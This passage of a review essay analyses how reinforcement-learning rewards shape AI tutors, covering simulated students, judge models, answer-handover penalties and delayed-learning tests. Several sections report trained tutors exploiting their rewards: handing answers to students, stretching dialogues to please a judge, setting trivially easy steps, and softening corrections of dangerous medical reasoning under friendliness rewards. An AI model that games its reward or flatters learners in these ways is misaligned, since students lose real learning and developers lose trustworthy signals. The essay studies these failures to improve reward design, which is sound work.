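The handover figure in the last row is unreliable. Without hidden words, the tutor often reasoned for so long that it ran out of space, and 27% of its messages reached the student empty, so they couldn't give anything away.

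Removing the gates doubled the rate of handover but hardly changed the simulated gain. The new test removed the extra reward for telling but still rewarded it as much as guiding. According to Macina and colleagues, the student's gain levelled off at about 0.24 whether it worked out a solution or copied one. This makes sense for a simulated student, because a method that appears in its own turns is equally useful text at test time whether the student devised it or took it from the tutor. A person who copies a method, however, may be unable to use it the next day.

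The training algorithm learns only from differences in reward between dialogues on the same problem, so a behaviour that doesn't lower the reward persists. If handovers and guided dialogues receive the same reward on average, a handover is as likely to score above the group's average as below it. Training then doesn't consistently favour either one, and the tutor largely keeps the habits of the language model it started from, which usually include explaining.

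The gates supply the missing cost, and because telling no longer earns extra reward, even an unreliable judge is enough. Suppose telling and guiding both lead to a gain of 0.24, and the judge catches only half of all handovers. Telling then earns

0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.02,

compared with 0.24 for guiding. In the earlier TutorRL example, where telling led to a solve rate of 0.9 and guiding to 0.6, a judge that caught half of all handovers would leave telling with 0.65 when λ is 0.5, so telling would still win. This is probably why Macina and colleagues could use the same settings for models from 4 to 27 billion parameters, without searching for the right penalty for each.

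The near-transfer test matters too. When the student was instead tested again on the tutored problem, handover rose from 31% to 47%, even though the gates were still in place. An answer that the tutor had got the student to write down would help on that test, so the incentive to tell had probably returned, and the gates caught only some of the cases.

Even with the full method, 31% of the small tutor's dialogues contained handovers, compared with 5% to 7% for two of Google's Gemini models that the researchers only prompted to tutor. Training used a different, more lenient judge model than the test did, and the tutor received no penalty for any handover that judge missed. The largest EDUARDO tutor had a handover rate of 9% both before and after training. Among the models whose starting rate the researchers could measure reliably, training clearly reduced handovers in only one, from 98% to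 32%.

The comparison also relies on one training run for each of the four versions, all at one model size. The handover rates have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, but that margin reflects the choice of test problems, not variation between training runs. The gap between 31% and 61% is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between 31% and 47% could shrink if someone repeated the training.

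### Teaching moves that training added and removed

The reward in EDUARDO doesn't favour any particular way of teaching, so changes in the tutor's style are evidence of what the reward encouraged. Macina and colleagues measured these changes using 13 teaching moves from TutorMoments, a benchmark that Zhang, Ross and colleagues built from records of real tutoring and described in *When Help is Unhelpful*. The 27-billion-parameter tutor responded to 100 situations from the benchmark before and after training, with the same simple instructions both times, and a language model classified its moves.

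| Teaching move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for a justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

As expected, the trained tutor explained and supplied answers less often, since the handover gate penalises both. It could have passed the gate with hints or analogies, but instead it asked students for justification more often. These requests make students write out their reasoning, which the hidden-words test rewards. In one example, a student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic. The untrained model explained how the sequences differed, and the student replied "Okay". The trained tutor asked how they differed, and the student explained that one adds two each time while the other multiplies by two.

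Macina and colleagues describe this as a discovery, because neither the reward nor the tutor's instructions named the move. But the instructions used in training told the tutor that students remember best what they choose, work out and "put into their own words", so training may have strengthened a behaviour that the instructions already suggested.

Prompting can also produce much of the same behaviour. When the researchers gave general-purpose models the benchmark's scoring criteria, those models did more than the trained tutor to press students to reason rigorously. With the criteria, Claude Opus 4.8's score for this rose from 0.48 to 0.92 out of 1, and the trained tutor's rose from 0.44 to 0.67. When the prompts left out the criteria, the trained tutor scored higher than these models on two of the three. It also used far less computation per reply.

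The tutor stopped assigning independent work altogether, because such work helps students on later problems and EDUARDO's reward ends with a test right after a single problem. Suppose asking a student to work alone lowers the gain on that first test from 0.30 to 0.25, but raises the gain on a test two lessons later from 0.20 to 0.35. A reward that ends with the first test would include only the loss of 0.05. To include the later gain, the developers would have to train over a series of problems, which would take more computation and a simulated student whose knowledge carries over from one lesson to the next.

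Affirmation stayed rare because it did not affect the reward, whereas the reward in Olukola and Rahimi's simulation was based partly on engagement and led to frequent encouragement. Neither reward measured how much encouragement students need.

TutorMoments also gives a reason not to judge tutors by handover alone. Ai2, the research institute that released it, argues that most tutoring benchmarks reward a single behaviour, such as never giving the answer, whether or not it suits the student at that moment. The same criticism applies to rewards. EDUARDO's handover gate partly addresses this by permitting more help after an attempt, but it treats a student who has been stuck for ten turns the same as one who has made a single guess. EDUARDO also penalises a tutor for withholding help too long only through the gain on the test.

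### Rewarding the student's next reply

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used a much shorter horizon, rewarding a tutor's message for the predicted chance that the student's next reply would be correct. They started from recorded mathematics dialogues between human tutors and a simulated student. At each point in a dialogue, they collected four possible next messages, one from the human tutor and three from language models.

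Each message got two scores. A knowledge-tracing model predicted the probability y of a correct reply, and GPT-4o rated the quality of the teaching, which the researchers rescaled to a number r between 0 and 1. The combined score was

w × y + (1 − w) × r,

with w usually at 0.5. Whenever two messages differed by more than 0.1, training made the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The tutor thus learned from a fixed set of messages, while the tutors in TutorRL and EDUARDO learned from their own conversations.

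The trained tutor raised the predicted chance of a correct reply to 0.65, mainly by setting easier and more concrete tasks. The figure was 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained tutor's teaching score was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

In one problem, a shopkeeper buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student has confused revenue with profit. The human tutor pointed out the mistake and told the student to try again, a reply with a predicted success of 0.33. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total (0.59). The trained tutor suggested finding the cost of half a dozen first and asked what $50 divided by 2 is (0.84).

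The last question is easy because the tutor has already decided what to calculate. As the judge, GPT-4o gave both its own message and the trained tutor's the top score of 10, so only the easier question would make their combined scores differ. The message with the easier question would score 0.92 and the other about 0.80, a large enough gap for training to favour the easier question. The calculation resembles the small pieces of arithmetic that TutorRL's low-penalty tutors left to their students, although Scarlatos and colleagues say the tasks usually involved more than that. In another dialogue, the tutor asked how long a 200-gigabyte download takes at 2 gigabytes a minute, so the student had to set up the calculation.

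The tutor's habit of breaking problems into manageable steps isn't bad in itself, since this is a standard way to help someone who is stuck. But the reward doesn't specify when the steps should get larger again. If a student answers ten easy questions correctly but never learns to choose the steps, the tutor still earns close to the maximum reward every time. The teaching score is meant to prevent oversimplification, and raising w from 0 towards 1 generally lowered it.

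The evidence for the predictions is also thin. Two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply, and on average they placed the trained tutor first. But their rankings barely agreed with each other (0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No real students took part in the training or in the recorded dialogues, which Scarlatos and colleagues call their most significant limitation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Macina and colleagues also trained and tested only with simulated students. None of the three projects tested a person after tutoring, either immediately or after a delay.

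Nam and colleagues rewarded their policy only for the outcome of the whole conversation, to avoid favouring an easy next question. The policy chooses among four kinds of move and was trained on simulated dialogues about a single problem on average speed. The simulated student succeeded on that problem more often with this policy than with a prompted tutor. On seven new problems, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, even though moves such as asking a question or regaining a student's attention ought to be useful in any problem. The TutorRL and EDUARDO tutors, each trained on well over a thousand problems, did improve their simulated students' results on problems outside their training sets.

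## Simulated students and automatic judges as the source of reward

The TutorRL and EDUARDO tutors learned from conversations with a language model because training requires too many conversations to hold with real students. TutorRL's method needs eight dialogues on each problem, which would come to almost 70,000 dialogues for EDUARDO's 8,671 problems. If each took ten minutes, real students would spend more than 11,000 hours talking to an unfinished tutor, not counting the tests that produce the reward.

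The training algorithm compares the eight dialogues with one another, so they should all start from the same state of knowledge. Recruiting more students would not ensure this, because different students know different things, and a student who has finished one dialogue knows more at the start of the next. A language model with fixed weights can start every dialogue from the same state.

Training also requires the tutor to try bad moves, which raises an ethical problem. The medical tutor trained by He and colleagues received a large penalty for serious failures. Early in training, 8–12% of its attempts incurred this penalty, mostly for unsafe medical advice or badly formed replies. A simulated medical student can receive unsafe advice without later harming a patient.

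Real students can supply the reward when the tutor has few options and the result comes quickly. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* describes policies that used students' records to learn which help to show after a mistake. In a randomised comparison covering more than 166,000 practice sessions in six science courses, these policies raised the rate of correct second attempts by 5–15% over randomly chosen help.

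Old records are less useful when the software that produced them varied its teaching little. In one dataset used in *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data*, the software had set a narrow range of difficulties regardless of the student's ability, and the new policies ended up close to the old one. A tutor that writes its own sentences faces this limit constantly, because the records rarely contain the sentence it would write.

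### Errors, response to help and speed of learning

A simulated student should make the kinds of mistakes real students make, or the tutor will practise diagnosing the wrong ones. It should also learn more from good help than from bad, and at a plausible speed. If one hint is always enough, the tutor gets no practice at responding when a hint fails.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated replies with those of real children in about 1,900 online conversations between human tutors and middle-school students working on mathematics problems. At each turn, a simulator read the real conversation so far and wrote the student's next message. One simulator was GPT-4.1 with a role-play prompt adapted from TutorRL. Another was a much smaller model trained on the children's messages.

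| Simulated student | Same type of reply | Right or wrong when the real student was | Same mistake as the real student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted to reason first | 58% | 59% | 1% |
| Small model trained on real messages | 68% | 58% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the student's behaviour in that conversation | 51% | 68% | 19% |

The last simulator had information about the conversation it was predicting, and it still reproduced fewer than one in five mistakes. No simulator could score 100%, since the same child might answer differently on another day. To train a tutor, a simulator also only needs to produce a realistic mix of mistakes and replies, not copy a particular child exactly.

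The prompted models also got the mix of messages wrong. They answered correctly and asked for information too often, and too rarely wandered off topic or merely acknowledged the tutor. When a tutor invited a student to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes", while a prompted model thanked the tutor and named the option it would choose. Real messages averaged about four words, compared with eleven for one prompted model and two for the trained model. None of the simulators adapted well to individuals, such as a student who sounded helpless throughout. A tutor trained on these simulators would get little practice with the "idk" messages that real students send to Khanmigo.

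In EDUARDO, Macina and colleagues used an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters as the student. It tries to solve the problems itself rather than role-playing a student, and it often fails, so its mistakes are genuine, though they are still a language model's mistakes. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks a child's limited working memory, feelings and misconceptions. Its weights never change, so anything it "learns" is only text in the current conversation.

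### Small differences in simulated gain

EDUARDO's simulated gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves on a new problem. It proved a poor way to rank tutors. Macina and colleagues tested many tutors on the same 494 problems.

| Tutor | Simulated gain | Dialogues with answer handover |
|---|---|---|
| EDUARDO, 27 billion parameters | 0.29 | 9% |
| EDUARDO, 4 billion parameters | 0.25 | 31% |
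| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 0.24 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 0.21 | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.19 | 98% |
| TutorRL | 0.13 | 83% |
| The model TutorRL started from | 0.14 | 93% |

According to Macina and colleagues, every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29, while TutorRL and the model it started from still scored 0.13 and 0.14, although both usually gave the answer away. Even this modest gap depends on which tutors count as competent. Qwen3-14B scored 0.19 but gave away the solution in almost every dialogue. Many of its dialogues were cut short, so its figures are unreliable, but its score is closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to TutorRL's.

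For a student who starts with 4 right answers out of 16, a gain of 0.29 means about 7.5 right answers after tutoring, and a gain of 0.13 means about 5.6. This difference of roughly two answers is about as much as chance alone typically moves the result of 16 attempts, so the score from one dialogue is hardly enough to distinguish the best tutor from one that tells the student everything. Averaging over many dialogues removes this noise, but the averages are still close together.

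Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the simulated student's gain comes from its own attempts. A language model that has written out one solution may do better on a similar problem regardless of what the tutor said in between. Testing a tutor that replies only "go on" would show how large this effect is. The researchers treat the simulated gain as evidence that training raised the reward it optimized, and base their claims about teaching quality on other benchmarks.

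### A chess tutor trained with imitated players

In *StudentSim* (September 2026), researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois tried to build a better simulated student from real people's records in chess, English writing and mathematics. They first trained one model per subject on many students' records, so that it learned common mistakes and how to use a tutor's explanation. They then made a separate copy for each of 60 students and trained it further on that student's records. For chess, the shared stage used 100,000 records from 100 players, and each individual stage used 1,000 records.

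The simulated students were tested on fidelity and responsiveness. Fidelity is how well a simulated student reproduces the real student's response, such as the move a player actually made. Responsiveness is how often it switches from a wrong response to the correct one after reading the tutor's guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity, StudentSim | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 |
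|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| English writing | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

The fidelity advantage is large in chess and small elsewhere. The responsiveness scores are harder to interpret, because they count changes towards the correct answer rather than towards what the real student did next. The chess records come from ordinary online games. A language model wrote the guidance afterwards, and a chess engine supplied the move the simulator was supposed to switch to. A simulator that always followed the guidance would score 1.0, although real students often misunderstand good advice.

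A simulated student that follows guidance too readily makes the reward worse at distinguishing good tutoring from bad. Suppose clear guidance corrects 70% of real students and muddled guidance corrects 40%, while the simulated student improves 95% of the time with clear guidance and 90% with muddled guidance. The advantage of clear guidance then shrinks from 30 percentage points to 5. Clear guidance still earns more reward on average, but a small bias elsewhere could make muddled guidance score higher.

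The researchers trained a tutor using the shared chess model, not the individual copies, as the simulated student. In each episode, the tutor saw a position and a real player's bad move and wrote guidance. The simulated student then chose again, and a chess engine scored the improvement. A second tutor was trained the same way, except that GPT-5.4 played the student. A third tutor had no RL training. Eight competitive players, who didn't know which tutor had written each response, gave 74 sets of ratings.

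| Tutor | Responses without a misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim came first on every measure, but its reward had two extra parts. One scored whether the explanation followed the intended teaching style, and the other penalised errors about the board, such as naming the wrong square. The tutor's lead was largest on personalisation and accuracy, which these parts directly concern. On guidance, which they targeted less directly, the tutor led the GPT-5.4-trained one by 0.23 points.

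The researchers argue that the extra parts count in the simulator's favour because they read its internal activity, and GPT-5.4 does not expose its own. A developer could still have paired GPT-5.4 with a separate check for errors about the board, and that comparison would show how much the simulated student contributed. The experiment does show that a chess engine alone can't guarantee a sound reward. The engine scores only the student's new move, so the tutor earns full credit when a strong model finds a good move despite a false explanation.

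### Testing a policy on other student models

Developers of sequencing policies met the same problem earlier. They fit a model of learning to data, derived the best policy for that model, and used the same model to predict how well the policy would work. Any mistake in the model made the policy look better than it was, because the policy had been optimized for a model that contained the mistake.

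Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, proposed testing each policy on several student models, including some that were not used to produce it. The results form a grid with a row for each policy and a column for each model. The invented scores below illustrate the method, using the Taipei model's assumption that harder exercises always teach more.

| Policy | If harder exercises always teach more | If exercises far above the student's level teach nothing |
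|---|---|---|
| Always the hardest exercise | 85 | 40 |
| Gradually harder exercises | 75 | 70 |
| Mostly easy exercises | 60 | 60 |

A developer who looked only at the first column of scores would choose the hardest exercises. Across the whole grid, the gradual policy is the better choice because it does well under either assumption. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill applied the method to a fractions tutor and a concept-learning task, to show that it could identify both promising policies and those likely to do poorly with real students. The method can't detect a mistake that all the models share, so a tedious policy will pass if every model assumes that students never get bored.

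Developers of conversational tutors now run similar tests. *PEARL* describes a tutor trained with a simulated student that has an explicit list of mastered skills and five traits, including perseverance and attention. Training raised the tutor's score by 13.3 points with this student, and by 11.0 and 14.9 points with two simulated students from other projects, so the tutor had not merely adapted to one simulator. However, the same automatic judge gave all the scores, so the test does not show whether the gains would hold under a different judge.

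### Teaching scores from a judge

PEARL's reward comes from a language model that reads the whole dialogue and scores it on eight dimensions: accuracy, withholding the answer, completeness, manageable mental load, guiding questions, prompting students to reflect on their thinking, adapting to the student, and emotional support. If the tutor leaves the problem unfinished, all eight scores drop to zero, so it can't earn points for warmth or good questions alone.

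The training algorithm compares dialogues on each dimension separately, relative to the spread of scores in the group, and then averages the results. This largely avoids the problem in Olukola and Rahimi's mixed reward, where differences in scale let encouragement outweigh mastery.

The judge's scores still encouraged long conversations. RL raised the average score from 81.5 to 88.6 but stretched dialogues from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. A longer dialogue gives a tutor more opportunities to ask guiding questions and prompt reflection, whether or not the student needs them. The researchers therefore added a penalty for length. They had already rounded each dimension's score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the penalised score became

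lower limit + (rounded score − lower limit) × γⁿ,

where n is the number of turns beyond the shortest completed dialogue in the group, γ is a number up to 1, and the lower limit is 0.1 below the rounded score. A dialogue rated 0.9 can therefore fall towards 0.8 but never below a dialogue rated 0.7, however long it is.

When all the dialogues in a group have the same rounded score, length is the only remaining difference, and dividing by the small spread magnifies the effect of even this small penalty. This is probably why the penalty cut dialogues from 15.0 rounds to 6.9. The average score rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9, so most of the extra conversation had been unnecessary even for a high score from the judge.

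To check the judge, the researchers had two experienced teachers compare 300 pairs of dialogues. The judge picked the same dialogue as the teachers in 82.0% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It agreed with them in 94.3% of the clear cases but only 69.3% of the close ones. The lower figure may be more relevant to training, because the algorithm compares several attempts by the same tutor on the same problem, which are often similar. On close pairs, the judge would reinforce the worse dialogue almost a third of the time. These errors slow training down if they are random, but if they consistently favour a certain style, training will produce that style.

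Other judges agreed with the teachers less often. The scoring model from MathTutorBench, a benchmark for mathematics tutors, agreed with them in 50.7% of pairs. It appears to be the same model that rated the small EDUARDO tutor above human teachers in 78% of cases. Macina and colleagues used it on single replies and the PEARL researchers used it on whole dialogues, so it may just have been unsuited to whole dialogues. Even so, the 78% deserves less weight than teachers' own preferences.

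### Agreeable tutors and unsafe reasoning

A judge can also reward a tutor for being pleasant at the expense of correcting mistakes. In early experiments with their medical tutor, He and colleagues found that rewards for friendliness or positive sentiment made the tutor too agreeable. When a simulated student proposed a dangerous medical inference, the tutor sometimes softened the correction or left it out. A medical student could leave such a lesson satisfied and more confident in a harmful idea.

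He and colleagues responded by adding a veto to the reward. A language model scores the tutor's structure, its analysis of the students, and its clinical accuracy and safety, and the reward is normally the sum of these scores. If the tutor makes a serious factual or safety error, or breaks the required format, the reward becomes −15 whatever its other scores, so good questions can no longer compensate for unsafe advice.

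Removing the veto lowered the tutor's score for medical professionalism and safety from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10 on one set of cases and from 8.53 to 7.15 on another. Its scores for teaching strategy and managing the group hardly changed, so a reviewer looking only at those two scores would have missed the drop.

During training, the share of attempts that triggered the veto fell below 2%. This could mean that the tutor became safer, or that it learned to make errors the judge overlooked. He and colleagues therefore planted mistakes in 300 simulated cases and checked the results by hand. The tutor corrected 88.5% of the mistakes, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4o. A correction counted only if the simulated student admitted the error and revised it in the next turn, so the result also depends on how readily that student accepts correction.

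### When the judge and the student share a bias

The student and the judge are often both language models trained on similar text, so they may err in the same direction. For example, a simulated student that writes full, polite sentences will answer a long chain of guiding questions. If the judge gives high scores to guiding questions, the tutor earns a high reward for a lesson that a tired twelve-year-old would abandon after the third question. Running more simulated dialogues would reduce the random error in the average reward but would not correct this shared bias.

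Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two judges each pass 20% of bad dialogues and their errors are independent, 4% of bad dialogues get past both. If they pass the same ones, 20% still get through. He and colleagues had GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 score the same 100 cases and got broadly the same ranking of tutors from each. The ranking is therefore probably not due to a quirk of one judge, but all three could share a bias.

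PEARL's simulated student had a much larger advantage over two rivals when a model judged it than when human experts did, though the two tasks differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the realism of its dialogues at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.88 and 3.49 for the rivals. The experts guessed whether individual replies came from a real student, and were right 61.8% of the time for PEARL's student and 63.3% and 65.3% for the others.

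Using different models for training and testing is a partial remedy, because it can expose a tutor that has only learned to score well with one particular judge. Macina and colleagues trained with a Qwen judge and tested with a Gemini one, and they also used a different simulated student for one benchmark. But the Gemini model that judged the test dialogues had also written the new problems for the training reward. It also rated its own tutoring, and Macina and colleagues mark those ratings as self-judged.

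Reference answers and chess engines can check a tutor without relying on a language model's judgment, but only for the part of teaching that has a right answer. Human judges can assess the rest. In blind comparisons, teachers preferred the trained PEARL tutor to the model it started from 66% of the time, counting ties as half. They also preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to the PEARL tutor. Three experts gave the medical tutor an average of 8.73 out of 10, compared with 8.41 for OpenAI's o3, but scored the two almost equally on professionalism and safety (8.57 and 8.52). Two hundred medical students also rated the medical tutor slightly above o3, but their ratings reflect their impressions of the lessons rather than what they could do afterwards.

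Human ratings can't show whether a simulated student responds to teaching as a person would. Adak and colleagues point out that a simulator may sound realistic and still react unrealistically to help. A more direct check would be to simulate teaching experiments that researchers have already run with real students. If a simulator can't predict which of two known methods worked better, its ranking of two new ones is a weak basis for training. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend randomised tests with real students before any widespread use of a tutor trained this way.

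## Short-run gains and later learning

TutorRL and EDUARDO test their simulated students as soon as the dialogue ends, and those students do not forget over time. A real student may need the method again in next month's exam or next year's course. The teaching that works best for an immediate test may not work best by then, so which tutoring policy looks better can depend on when students are tested.

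### How the ranking flips

Suppose a tutor can either make a student cram, repeating one kind of exercise until the answers come easily, or spread the same exercises over several days. The invented scores below show the share of questions the student answers correctly on the day practice ends and a month later.

| Practice | Test today | Test in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cramming | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Spacing | 0.7 | 0.6 |

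A policy rewarded for today's test learns to cram, and one rewarded for the test in a month learns to space. A developer can also reward both, giving the later test a weight w and today's test the rest. Cramming then earns

(1 − w) × 0.9 + w × 0.4 = 0.9 − 0.5w,

while spacing earns

(1 − w) × 0.7 + w × 0.6 = 0.7 − 0.1w.

The two are equal when w is 0.5. Cramming wins below that weight and spacing wins above it.

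The usual way of adding up rewards discounts later ones. With any discount, the test in a month counts for less than the test today, so w stays below 0.5 and the policy still chooses cramming. Extending the horizon to include the later test therefore doesn't change the policy in this case. Spacing does better if the student needs the skill repeatedly. If there were three monthly tests after today's and spacing kept its lead of 0.2 on each, the policy would choose spacing with any monthly discount factor above about 0.54.

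Delaying the test briefly may not be enough either. If both scores fell in a straight line over the month, spacing would overtake cramming after 15 days. If each fell by a constant percentage per day, it would do so after 11 to 12 days. In both cases, a test after one week would still favour cramming.

### Atkinson's vocabulary experiment

Atkinson's German course showed a reversal of this kind with real students, and the policy easily beat random order on a delayed test. *Optimizing the Learning of a Second-Language Vocabulary* (1972) compares the policy and random order with letting students choose the words themselves. All the groups practised 84 words on a computer and took the test a week later.

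| Order of words | Right answers during practice | Right answers a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Most | 38% |
| Chosen by the student | Fewer | 58% |
| Chosen by the policy | Fewest | 79% |

Much of the difference during practice comes from which words the students saw. Random order keeps bringing back words they already know, which are easy to get right. The policy stopped showing a word once its model estimated that the student had probably learned it for good, and used the time for other words. Its students made more mistakes because they were working on words they still had to learn. A training algorithm rewarded for right answers during the session would have selected random order over both alternatives.

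Atkinson also avoided waiting a week for each reward by basing the policy on the model's predictions of which words students would remember. Developers can still use this method, but the policy depends on how well the model describes forgetting.

### Desirable difficulties

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994. Besides spacing, these difficulties include mixing problem types instead of practising each in a block, and trying to recall material instead of rereading it.

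Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explain these effects by distinguishing two strengths of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily something comes to mind now, and storage strength is how firmly the person has learned it. A test during practice mainly reflects retrieval strength, which is high just after studying and soon declines. In their theory, recalling something that has begun to fade adds more to storage strength than recalling something still fresh. If a tutor waits until recall takes some effort, its students will therefore make more errors but remember more.

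In a 2006 study by Roediger and Karpicke, students read a short passage, then either reread it or tried to write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the students who reread it recalled 81% and those who practised recall remembered 75%. After a week, the figures were 42% and 56%. Rereading led by 6 points on the first test and trailed by 14 on the second, so a reward based on a weighted average of the two scores would favour recall practice if the later test had more than 30% of the weight.

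Rewarding a tutoring policy for causing errors would be as misguided as rewarding it for avoiding them, because difficulty has no value in itself. A student who can't recall a word and gets no correction gains little from trying, and Bjork counts a difficulty as desirable only if the learner can overcome it.

### A simulated student who never forgets

*PedagoReLearn* (Hallmark, 2026), an engineering-education paper, studied what a policy learns to do when its student model contains no forgetting. The simulated student has a mastery level from 0 to 3 for each concept, and this level never drops. At each step, the policy teaches, sets a quiz or reviews earlier material. It loses 1 point for every step, gains 1 for a right quiz answer, loses 0.2 for a wrong one, and gains 500 when the student reaches the top level in every concept.

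The trained policy finished in 25 or 26 steps on average, depending on how much detail it had about the student. A fixed cycle of teaching, quizzing and reviewing took about 37. Quizzes made up 36% to 39% of the policy's steps, compared with a third in the fixed cycle. Hallmark calls the policy "quiz-dominant" and attributes this to the absence of forgetting in the simulation. A correct quiz answer immediately offsets the penalty for the step, while a review protects the student from a loss that can't occur.

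The tilt towards quizzes is small, about one more than an even split would give in a session of 25 or 26 steps. Because the sessions are shorter, the student gets fewer quizzes than in the fixed cycle, about 9 or 10 instead of 12. Reviews fall further, from about 12 to 8, and a student who forgets would probably be worse off with fewer of them. Hallmark treats the preference for quizzes as contrary to research on lasting learning, but quizzes also make students recall what they learned, as the more successful group in Roediger and Karpicke's study did.

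Hallmark did not train the same policy on a student who forgets, so the tilt may not come from the lack of forgetting. The extra point for a correct quiz answer could produce it by itself. Oddly, the paper's efficiency comparison also gives a random policy exactly the same average as the fixed cycle, 37.33 steps, with no variation between runs.

Hallmark proposes letting mastery decay, adding the time since the last recall to the state, and rewarding mastery that lasts. It predicts that the policy would then review more often and space its reviews. That would be a useful test, although the spacing the policy learned would still depend on the forgetting rate its designer chose.

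### Better marks now and worse marks next year

Human teaching can produce the same conflict over a much longer period. The United States Air Force Academy randomly assigns students to instructors in compulsory courses, and all instructors of a course use the same syllabus and exams. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used the records of more than 10,000 academy students to compare their results in the current course with their results in the later courses that built on it.

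When an instructor's students did unusually well in introductory calculus, those students tended to do worse in later courses. On average, less experienced instructors without doctorates raised current marks but lowered later ones, and more experienced instructors with doctorates did the opposite. Students gave better ratings to instructors who raised their current marks.

The records don't show what happened in the lessons. Less experienced instructors may have kept closer to what the exam covered, while more experienced ones spent time on ideas that helped students only later. Students who had earned good marks easily might also have put less effort into the next course.

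A tutoring policy rewarded for marks on the current course's exam, or for student ratings, would have favoured the way of teaching that did worse in the next course. This is true even though the exam was a reasonable reward, since everyone took the same one, without help, after months of teaching. The exam in Taipei also came at the end of its course, so its results can't rule out such an effect.

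Carrell and West could detect the reversal because the later courses were compulsory and the academy therefore had marks for nearly everyone. To do the same, the vendor of a mathematics tutor would need records from another school, possibly from years after the student stopped using the product.

### When the help disappears

Gains from AI tutors can reverse within an hour. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practice mathematics under three conditions. Some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. Others used a version that was instructed to give hints instead of answers and was given information from teachers about each problem. The rest had no AI. All the students then took an exam without AI or books.

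| Help during practice | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with hints | 127% higher | No clear difference |

A reward for practice marks would favour both versions over no AI, although one lowered exam marks and the other made no clear difference to them. A training algorithm could exploit the short horizon of such a reward, but that did not happen here, because nobody had trained either version on practice or exam marks.

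Bastani and colleagues gave the exam in the same session as the practice, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the harm they found. The important change was that students no longer had the chatbot. A developer therefore has to decide both when to test students and whether they can use the tutor during the test. A test a month later with the tutor available could miss this harm.

Some accounts of the experiment mix up the two versions. Ramirez (2026), in *GPT-4 Made Students 127% Better at Homework and 17% Worse at Math*, pairs one group's practice gain with the other group's exam loss. Bailey (2026), in *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder, Not Easier*, stresses that better instructions largely removed the harm, though that is different from improving learning. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students may have lost interest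 in the hint version once they realised it would not give them the answers.

Unrestricted access doesn't always harm learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that access to an AI tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD compared with a textbook alone, in an experiment with 334 university students who had incentives to do well. Students who could use the tutor throughout did better than those who had to read without it first. Again, the experiment compared ways of giving access and did not train a tutor on exam scores. The students were older than those in Turkey and may have been better at deciding when to ask for help.

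### Lower grades with little use

A trial at the University of Maryland found much larger losses, but few of the students in it used the AI tutor. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the autumn of 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, added the tutor to their courses. The university wanted the results before offering the tutor to all 40,000 of its students (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The tutor was based on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructors selected. Its developers had not trained it to raise course grades.

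Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. Across all the courses, including some that researchers could pair only with similar courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments, fell by 0.90 SD among sections of the same course. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have displaced other learning activities. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74% of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1%. Only 11% of requests involved practice or preparing for tests.

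Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that only about 15% of the students with access ever tried the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. Only two instructors had it set to guide students rather than answer them directly at the end of the term. Bartanen would have expected no measurable effect on grades.

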